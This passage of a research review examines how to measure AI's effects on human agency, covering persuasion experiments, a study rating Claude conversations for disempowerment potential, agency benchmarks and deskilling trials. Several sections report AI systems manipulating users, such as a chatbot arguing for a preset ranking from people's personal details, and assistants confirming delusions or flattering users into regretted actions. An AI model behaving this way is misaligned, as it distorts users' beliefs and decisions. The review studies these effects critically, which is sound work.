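| Rated the AI's ranking as right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personal arguments made people much more likely to change their ranking, but Rahman and colleagues detected no change in any of seven ratings of the AI, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. They may have missed small changes, particularly in likeability, which was slightly lower with personal arguments. Matching the chatbot's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their decisions or ratings.

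The researchers assigned the chatbot's ranking regardless of anyone's circumstances, so the chatbot helping people see which companies suited them can't explain the average movement towards that ranking. If the researchers had assigned a different order, the chatbot would have used the same person's job and income to argue for it. Some people may still have thought more carefully about their own priorities, since not all the extra changes were towards the AI's ranking.

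Unlike most people in the writing experiments, these participants noticed some influence. Asking about influence therefore revealed something that asking about trust and quality did not. But noticing the influence didn't stop it from changing their decisions. People who started further from the AI's ranking rated it as less correct, yet they moved further towards it on average, partly because they had more room to move.

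Rahman and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they felt in control, so the study can't show whether that feeling changed. The chatbot also regularly reminded everyone that the decision was theirs, which could make people feel more in control without reducing the chatbot's influence on them.

### Why measure the feeling anyway

People care about being in control, sometimes more than about convenience. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm. Full automation took less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher among those who steered the arm themselves. Yang and colleagues found that people wanted more control when the stakes were higher, such as when a robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. If users value feeling in control, a system that takes that feeling away has a drawback, even if its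 decisions are excellent.

Feeling in control may also affect whether people step in when a system makes a mistake. A clerk who thinks he can't change the outcome has little reason to check a file. Some evidence suggests that a sense of control changes behaviour, though not always for the better. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same.

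None of the experiments here tested whether people who feel more in control correct more of an AI's mistakes. A researcher could test this by including some wrong recommendations and randomly varying something that affects how in control people feel but not their authority, such as how often the screen says the decision is theirs. If the feeling matters, the group that feels more in control should correct more of the mistakes without rejecting more good advice.

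Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and think about their responsibility. Such designs make sense when people have the time and information to act on that responsibility. The Polish clerks often had neither, so such a design might only have made them feel guilty about decisions they couldn't properly check.

A high score for feeling in control can't show that a person's input affected the outcome, since people can be satisfied with settings that do nothing. It also can't show that the system didn't change their opinions, that their beliefs are true or that their reasons are their own. Sharma and colleagues found that users even tend to approve of conversations with more potential to disempower them.

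A low score is often more useful to an employer than a high one. If loan officers have full authority to overrule a model but say they don't feel free to, the bank should find out why. They may lack time or fear a reprimand, as the clerks did.

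## Whether decisions still reflect the user's own values

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should take a better-paid job in another city. She feels in control throughout the conversation and accepts the job. A bank can eventually check a lending decision against the repayments, but no outcome would prove that she should have stayed. Whether she should have depends on how much she cares about money, interesting work and living near her parents, and nobody recorded this before the conversation.

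People bring many decisions that have no single right answer to general-purpose assistants. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) don't work for these decisions because both measures need a right answer. The decisions have to be judged against the person's own values, which researchers rarely know.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for warning signs of disempowerment in a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. AI models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect privacy.

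A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, 7.35% of the original set. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

The scales measure disempowerment potential, which is how far a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. If a user worries that his headaches mean a brain tumour, and the assistant explains that headaches have many causes and recommends a doctor, the potential for reality distortion is "none". The rating is "moderate" if the assistant tells a user that clicking sounds from a television could well mean a neighbour is spying through it. It is "severe" if the assistant confirms that a user's dead mother is sending her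 real messages about money.

Anthropic published most of these rates in its own account of the study:

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
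| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column counts conversations in which users gave some sign of what had happened to them. Some had come to believe conspiracy theories and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. Others had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then come back to say it didn't sound like them and they regretted it.

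The rates varied widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues report that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, although Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%. In both sources, the rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Anthropic's chart shows about 1.2% for business and finance and about 3% for legal and government matters. These rates are low, but they come from consumers asking for help, so they are weak evidence about loan officers or judges using a system at work.

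### Agreement within one level

Sharma and colleagues checked Opus's ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. These were the three scales for potential and four for circumstances that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. Of the 350 pairs of ratings, 74% matched exactly and 96% were within one level.

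The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rater who always answered "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level of the truth for every conversation that isn't severe. Random guessing would be within one level 62.5% of the time if the four levels were equally common. But Opus differed from the person by two or more levels in only 13 of the 350 ratings, so it rarely confused a harmless conversation with an alarming one.

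This doesn't make the rates of severe potential accurate, because "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. Opus rated about 1 in 113 conversations as moderate for action distortion and 1 in 6,000 as severe. If 2% of the moderate ones were really severe, the severe rate would double.

False alarms could matter as much. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out a 1% error rate, especially because Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many severe cases. They warn against treating their figures as precise, and the evidence supports only a rough order of magnitude.

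The first filter also misses some relevant cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own models as judges. The Claude model judging a transcript might overlook the same kind of flattery that the Claude model writing it failed to avoid. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations to check whether this happened. But Anthropic had data that nobody else could have analysed, and the results don't make the company look good. Sharma and colleagues also published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other assistants.

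### Why they measured potential

Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for distortion because a single transcript rarely shows what a person values. If the woman with the job offer writes "thanks, I'll take it", nobody can tell from that whether the choice fits her values, and she may regret it a year later without telling the chatbot. They therefore think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low. That is true only if false alarms were rare, and they had only a handful of real examples for checking the instructions used to detect actual distortion.

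Potential is easier to rate, but two of the three scales depend heavily on how much the user hands over. Someone who sensibly asks for direction on many decisions could get the same rating as someone who has stopped thinking. The value scale can also produce ratings that are too low. If a user condemns a colleague and the assistant agrees, raters are instructed to choose "none" because the judgement is the user's own. They could therefore miss an assistant that turned a passing irritation into a lasting grudge.

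The study also doesn't show how well the potential for distortion predicts actual distortion, because Opus looked for signs of actual distortion only in conversations it rated as having at least moderate potential. It found signs in about one in ten conversations with that much potential for reality distortion, and in about one in fifty with that much potential for action distortion. The rates in lower-rated conversations are unknown.

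Users' ratings are an even poorer guide. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had higher approval than average, and the pattern held across subjects. People who send feedback aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. But if users had noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it, approval should have been lower.

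Approval fell below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values. This is partly a result of how the signs were defined, since they included expressions of regret. The ratings for actual distortion of value judgements are particularly doubtful, because Sharma and colleagues say they couldn't find a real example to test the classifier on. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval, as one would expect if they didn't know the beliefs were false.

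*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers much the same kind of data, but its results are more reassuring. It rates 250,000 chatbot conversations on a five-level scale, from the AI acting alone to complete human control, and finds that human-led collaboration is the most common. This doesn't conflict with the earlier results, because the scale measures only how involved the human is. The man whom an AI pressured into campaigning against a forest would score high on it if he led every step of the letter-writing.

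### Testing the assistant instead

Another approach leaves real users out altogether. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether 25 AI models behave in ways that should support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting willingly in their environment. They chose six behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
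|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value and faces a choice between it and something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
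| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the AI | 33.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and then rated their quality. Sturgeon and colleagues kept 500 varied ones. Each tested model replied once to each message. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored every reply by starting at ten points and deducting points for listed faults. For example, it deducted seven points if a student asked for guidance without the answer and the tested model gave the answer anyway.

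Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest of any developer's on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. This is partly because Sturgeon and colleagues avoided moral controversy by giving their simulated users values such as a love of palindromes or particular colours. An assistant that pushes back will tend to lose points on this test but gain them when a user asks it to make a life decision. Averaging the six behaviours into one score would hide this conflict.

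To check o3's scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.32 between each person and the average of the others. o3 therefore agreed with the average more closely than individual raters did, which is a reasonable argument for using it. But the people worked from much the same materials as o3, so their agreement with it shows that o3 applied the scoring rules roughly as people would, not that the rules capture agency.

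The benchmark can't measure a user's agency because its users are simulated, with no lives to decide about and no values that a bad answer could override. An assistant that declines to choose between two job offers scores well, whether a real person would then think the matter through or choose at random. Another person might disagree with a firm recommendation and understand her own priorities better as a result. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise.

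The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them. Scores changed so much between versions that they would be a poor guide to today's models. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. On clarifying questions, 12 of the older models scored under 10%, but the newest scored between 62% and 81%.

A more recent benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), uses whole conversations instead of single messages. Its simulated users write short messages, reveal their situation gradually and make typing mistakes. Instructions that steer the simulated user towards a set objective at particular turns made repeated conversations more consistent. Longer conversations are an improvement because pressure can build up over several turns. However, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used retail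 and airline customer-service tasks and concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of AI agents.

### People who say they gained

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Directly recruited participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave two-hour interviews at home or at work. After twelve of these interviews, the researchers held a second conversation with a friend or relative present, which could reveal where the participant's account differed from what others saw.

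Participants most often reported a stronger ability to shape their own lives. This is broader than feeling in control of a robot arm or a square on a screen. A woman in Singapore believed that writing better emails with AI had sped up her career and raised her pay. The parent of an autistic son had learned enough to judge whether clinicians knew their job. Others said AI helped them organise their thoughts or understand their emotions.

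These gains mattered more to them than mistakes. A chatbot told one business owner it would provide a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to do so. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

Many participants were also worried. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Few felt more able to influence the economy or the government. Some reported no gain, including a young man in Singapore who said his upbringing had already given him a sense of control over his life.

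Google funded this study and employed several of its authors, although 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product. A bigger problem is that the study included only daily users, which excluded people who had tried a chatbot, found that it made their lives worse and stopped using it. Beacock and colleagues also point out that people may feel more capable without being so.

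### How both pictures can hold

The study of Claude counted rare conversations, while the interviewers asked people to sum up months of use. Someone who has four conversations a day has nearly 1,500 a year. At the average rate, about one of those would have severe potential for reality distortion, and she could reasonably say that the rest had helped her. But the risk isn't spread evenly, so most people may have no such conversations and a few may have many.

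The two studies may also describe the same kind of person differently. One participant in New York had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She used AI as a trainer, nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. On Sharma and colleagues' scales, handing over so many decisions could count as moderate or severe potential for action distortion, but by her own account she took control of her life.

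Neither method establishes the facts needed to tell which description is right. If the manager was abusive and she wanted to leave her partner, the AI may have helped her act on her values. If the AI exaggerated what she told it, she may have acted on a false picture of both people. Her gratitude doesn't show which happened, because users in the Claude data who had adopted conspiracy theories were grateful too, including one who told Claude "you've opened my eyes".

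Beacock and colleagues found that people whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains. In the Claude data, signs of vulnerability were associated with more disempowerment potential. People in difficulty may therefore benefit most from an assistant while also facing the greatest risk of disempowerment.

Randomised trials give some reason to doubt that feeling more capable leads to a better life. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues note that this trial, like another by Kirk and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The people in the interviews may still be right about their own experience, because they had chosen to build AI into their lives and used it for much longer.

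### Asking before the advice and again later

A more direct test would record what people value before they receive any advice. The woman with the job offer could divide 100 points between pay, interesting work and living near her parents. If $w_i$ is the share she gives to each consideration and $r_i$ is how well a job does on it, from 0 to 10, then

$$\text{fit} = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Suppose she gives 20 points to pay, 30 to interesting work and 50 to her parents. The new job rates 9, 6 and 2 on these, so its fit is 4.6. Her current job rates 5, 5 and 9, so its fit is 7.0. By her stated values, the new job is a worse fit by 2.4 points.

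One such result would prove little, since she may have forgotten something important when she divided the points. But researchers could assign people at random to decide with or without the assistant. If people's choices matched their stated values less closely with the assistant than without it, the advice would be the likely cause. The job ratings would need to come from an independent source, or the assistant could make a poor job look like a good fit.

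A good conversation can also change what someone values. She might realise that she had listed her parents out of guilt and cared more about her work. The formula would wrongly count this as a loss, so researchers should ask her again after some weeks whether she still endorses her decision. People may defend a choice simply because they made it, but those who decided without the assistant would do that too, so comparing the groups is more informative than looking at either group's answers alone.

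Researchers have run parts of this test in several experiments. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) uses a decision with no right answer. Participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided how to split the money between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first stated a preference, then discussed it with ChatGPT or another person before deciding, while a control group decided without advice. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind changed how they split the money in this experiment.

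The 400 participants in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) chose a pension portfolio before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who started one point further from the recommendation ended up 0.93 points further from it on average, so most of the original differences remained. Adding a rationale to the advice made no detectable difference. The researchers also measured patience and risk tolerance, which are close to the values that matter for a pension, but used them only as statistical controls in this analysis. They could also have tested whether the advice moved each portfolio closer to one that suited that person's risk tolerance.

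Users' values can shift. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction and that the change was still there 14 days later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), by contrast, reports a temporary shift in people's priorities towards personal concerns. If some shifts fade and others last, a questionnaire given right after the conversation can't show which kind occurred, and the values it measures can't serve as a baseline for judging the decision.

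*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of career advice that came closer to the full design. Researchers randomly assigned people to do four days of career exercises either with an AI agent or in an ordinary online journal. Participants answered standard questionnaires about their career identity beforehand, afterwards and a month later. The researchers ran the trial twice, first with students and then with a national online sample, and those who used the agent finished the exercises less committed to their career plans. The agent may have undermined plans that suited them, or helped them notice plans they had never really wanted. A questionnaire about commitment can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking people later whether they were glad to have doubted their plans might.

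Later endorsement also has a weakness, because a manipulated person may endorse the result permanently. A moral view that lasts 14 days could be a considered change of mind or a lasting manipulation. Researchers could probe this by assigning the assistant's position at random, as in the experiment where a chatbot argued for a preset ranking of drug companies, and telling participants at the follow-up that it was random. Someone who accepted a job because the assistant's arguments were good can still stand by those arguments, but someone who accepted it because she thought the assistant had worked out what was best for her no longer has that reason.

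## What users can do once the system is gone

Researchers in the career trial questioned people again a month after the exercises had ended. The same idea works for skills. In a withdrawal test, researchers measure how well people do a task alone, give some of them the system, take it away and measure again. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the two measurements as $K_0$ and $K_1$. They are separate from the quality of the work people do with the AI's help, which can rise while their own ability stays flat or falls. The effect of the system is

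$$(K_1 - K_0)_{\text{with AI}} - (K_1 - K_0)_{\text{without AI}}$$

Measuring whether a system has reduced its users' skill requires a comparison with people who worked without it. Suppose a bank tests its loan officers on old files, gives some of them a model for a year, and then tests everyone again without it. The model's users fall from 70% correct to 66%. The other officers fall from 70% to 64% because the second test was harder, so the model's users finish two points ahead.

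Researchers have to assign people at random to a comparison group that does the same work over the same period and takes the same tests. If its members did no lending that year, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of practice. Without a comparison group, a fall in scores could come from the AI, a harder test, different cases or anything else that changed in the meantime.

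### Learning from advice

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran an early version of this test that lasted only minutes. People chose which of two meals contained more of a particular nutrient. Each fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, came up in three questions, first to test what people already knew, then with help, and then without it. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right for some facts, while for the comparison facts people learned only whether their answer was correct.

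Gajos and Mamykina measured gains as a share of the improvement still possible. Someone who went from 50% correct to 75% gained 0.5.

| What the AI showed | Gain while helped | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after people had answered alone | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

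In the first row, people gained 0.21 on facts the AI had helped with, but they gained almost as much on facts it hadn't helped with, so the 0.21 alone is not evidence that they learned from the AI. People detectably learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation without a recommendation, and a second sample gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think such an explanation through before they could use it. Answering before seeing the AI's advice, which reduces over-reliance in other studies, didn't help people learn.

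This doesn't show whether the learning lasts, since half the paid participants finished within six minutes. The participants also had no special expertise and nothing at stake.

### Skills people never acquire

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 high-school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised maths problems with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of solutions, and a third had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

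GPT Base raised practice grades by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127%, and its users did not score detectably lower on the exam. Practice grades therefore did not show how much students had learned. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning.

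The 17% gap doesn't mean that anyone got worse at maths. GPT Base users may have improved, just by less than the others.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a paper produced through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Anthropic calls the programmers mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

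On a 27-point scale, the AI group scored 4.15 points (0.738 standard deviations) lower than the group without AI. That is 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned the library by fixing these errors. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

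How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn.

Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. Among those Fan reviews, Contractor and Reyes found that students with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. Liu and colleagues found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 people. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Fan thinks the results depend on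 whether the person or the AI does the thinking. That also fits the maths and nutrition experiments, but Fan concedes that nobody has established it, because experimenters can't randomly assign how hard people think, only which interface they use.

### Skills doctors already had

The students and programmers were learning something new, but Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of an established skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors they studied had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). A common measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

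In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

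Because the switching was automatic, doctors couldn't save the AI for difficult patients and examine the easy ones without it. But the study had no comparison group of centres that carried on without AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The first period was also mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists time trends, changes in patients and season as remaining explanations. It found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills to AI.

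This wasn't quite a withdrawal test either, because the doctors still used the AI on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did take the AI away in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers measured the share in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

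| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months in the study by the last phase. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged rate could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which a comparison group would have solved.

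The Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, lasting only while they used the AI. The measures also differ, since the Norwegian one ignores polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Doctors may mainly have missed small growths, but advanced adenomas are too rare for 1,443 examinations to establish this.

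A better design would have randomly assigned when each centre introduced the AI. Centres still waiting for it would then have been the comparison group, subject to the same seasons and trends.

### From lost skill to lost control

Bastani and colleagues point out that users must check generative AI's output because it makes mistakes. The argument that people lose agency when they lose a skill builds on this. A person controls a decision only if they can overrule the system when it is wrong, and recognising its mistakes takes skill. Someone who has lost that skill is still allowed to overrule the system but has no good way to tell when they should. Losing a skill can therefore take away control, even though it may not be disempowering under the definition based on beliefs, values and actions.

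People have given up many skills and been better off. A reliable tool can free them to attend to the decisions they care about. A loan officer with a spreadsheet no longer works out compound interest by hand, and she can spend the time phoning applicants' employers instead. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI partly by what it leaves people able to do, but it accepts that near-complete delegation may be justified for routine, low-risk, reversible tasks.

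I think the objection is right about the spreadsheet, and it exposes a weak step in the argument. Recognising a mistake doesn't always take the same skill as doing the work. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, even if they couldn't have solved the equation themselves. Shen and Tamkin similarly argue that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, but that programmers will still need to read code, find errors in it and understand the concepts behind it to supervise the AI. So it is worrying that the largest gap they measured was in finding errors.

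In colonoscopy, the two skills are hard to separate, because a doctor who sees only the polyps the AI marks can't find the ones it misses.

The argument therefore covers the skills a person needs to catch serious mistakes that nothing else would catch in time, and to do work that can't wait when the system is unavailable. For the loan officer, these include reading accounts well enough to notice that the model has misclassified a seasonal business as a failing one, but not calculating compound interest.

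It also matters who needs the skill. A bank could let most officers lose it and employ a few specialists to check the model's recommendations. The bank would keep control of its lending, although the officers would have less control over their own decisions. But the specialists would have to learn the work somewhere, and Fan cites economists who model how automating entry-level tasks removes juniors' means of learning such skills.

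These studies measured what people could do alone. None tested the last step of the argument, that weaker skill makes people worse at overruling the AI. Researchers could test it by giving former users and people who never had the system advice after the withdrawal period, some of it wrong. They could then compare the groups' relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of right answers people keep when the AI contradicts them. If former users kept a smaller share, they would have lost some of their ability to control the decision. Otherwise, they might be able to do without the skill they lost.

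### Why few studies last long enough

Shen and Tamkin say skills ideally form over months or years, while their experiment took about an hour. Even in that hour, it was hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite a stricter warning. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure people complied. A year-long study of loan officers could not record their screens at home.

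Long studies also lose participants. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and three of its seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI models change in the meantime, so a five-year study might report on a system no one uses any more.

Effects in everyday use are probably smaller than in experiments, because people use AI in many different ways. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations instead of the 0.4 or so found in trials. By the usual sample-size formula, a study needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. It needs nearly 1,600 in each group for an effect of 0.1, and more if participants share classrooms or workplaces.

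AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what people can do without AI. Ordinary test scores can also mislead. Fan describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, in which supervised test results fell after ChatGPT's release while unsupervised ones rose. The unsupervised scores alone might have suggested that students were learning more. FutureEd notes that the study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

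Fan proposes combining the two kinds of data. Students who consent would take a test before using a general-purpose assistant in their courses. Researchers would then classify each exchange by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. The students would also take three supervised tests without AI: one immediately afterwards, one after a delay and one with unfamiliar problems. The last test could also show whether causal beliefs carry over to new tasks. A longer version would follow the students across several courses or semesters.

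These records alone couldn't show that delegating work to AI causes worse results, because weaker students might delegate more. Fan therefore adds an experiment that randomly assigns people to an assistant that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or only evaluates them. Fan's pilot also shows why purpose-built tests are needed. Its 181 university students scored well above their exam results on assignments with AI, but the assignments and the exams, taken without AI, also differed in format, stakes and timing.

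The plan is for students, and parts of it would be harder to carry out at a bank. Fan wants researchers, rather than the teachers who give grades, to hold the results, and students to be free to opt out without penalty. Loan officers would need the same protection from their managers. If they thought they could be fired for scoring poorly without the model, those who had lost the most skill would have the most reason to stay out of the study.

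## Whether users understand how the system works

A loan officer can keep all her skills and still misjudge when to overrule a model because she is mistaken about how it works. If she wrongly assumes that the model's inputs included an applicant's new job, she may accept a refusal she had good reason to question. Researchers use the term "mental model" for a user's beliefs about how a system turns inputs into outputs.

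### Three tests of a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from people's answers to questions. These test three different abilities:

| Ability | Question for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output for a new case | An applicant earns $40,000 a year, has missed two payments and wants to buy a van. Will the model recommend approval? |
| Saying how a changed input would change the output | The model recommended refusing this applicant. Would it still do so if she had missed no payments? |
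| Spotting where the system will fail | Which of these four applicants is the model most likely to misjudge? |

The answer to the last question might be an ice-cream seller whose latest accounts cover only the winter. The officer needs to know that the model doesn't account for the season and that ice-cream sales depend on it to identify him. An officer who had memorised the model's formula but knew nothing about the trade could answer the other two questions perfectly and still miss him.

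According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), researchers more often test whether people can predict a model's behaviour than whether their mental model as a whole is accurate, although the theoretical basis for prediction tests is less clear. People can do well on these tests just by assuming the system thinks as they do. The loan officer whose first answers matched the AI's on 70 of 100 files could have predicted those 70 recommendations by giving her own.

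Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, avoided this problem by labelling the inputs only with letters, so participants had no expectations about them. A bank can't do that with real loan files, but it can include test cases where the model's output goes against common sense.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

A proxy task is a simpler task that replaces the real decision in a study, such as predicting the AI's answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checks whether results from this task hold when people make the decision themselves.

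One study used photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. For half of the meals, it explained its judgement by showing four photographs of meals it classed as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's answers and explanations, 19 had only its answers, and 18 had no AI.

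| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| The same, when the AI's explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
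| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the photographs in the proxy task but the ingredient lists in the decision task, so a designer who had run only the proxy task would have chosen the photographs and expected users to prefer them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But they recruited people separately for each task and paid $5 for the decision task and $2 for the proxy task, so differences other than the task may have contributed.

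The proxy task also did not reveal the largest difference in accuracy. People resisted the AI's mistakes much better with photographs than with lists, but they predicted the AI equally well with either. Overall accuracy in the decision task would have hidden this difference too, because the AI was usually right. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with the AI's answers alone and 46% without AI. Even with explanations, they did no better than if they had copied the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

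When the AI's explanation was wrong, which is when an accurate mental model would have mattered most, people did worse than chance at predicting its answer. They had seen the true fat content, so they probably expected the AI to get the answer right.

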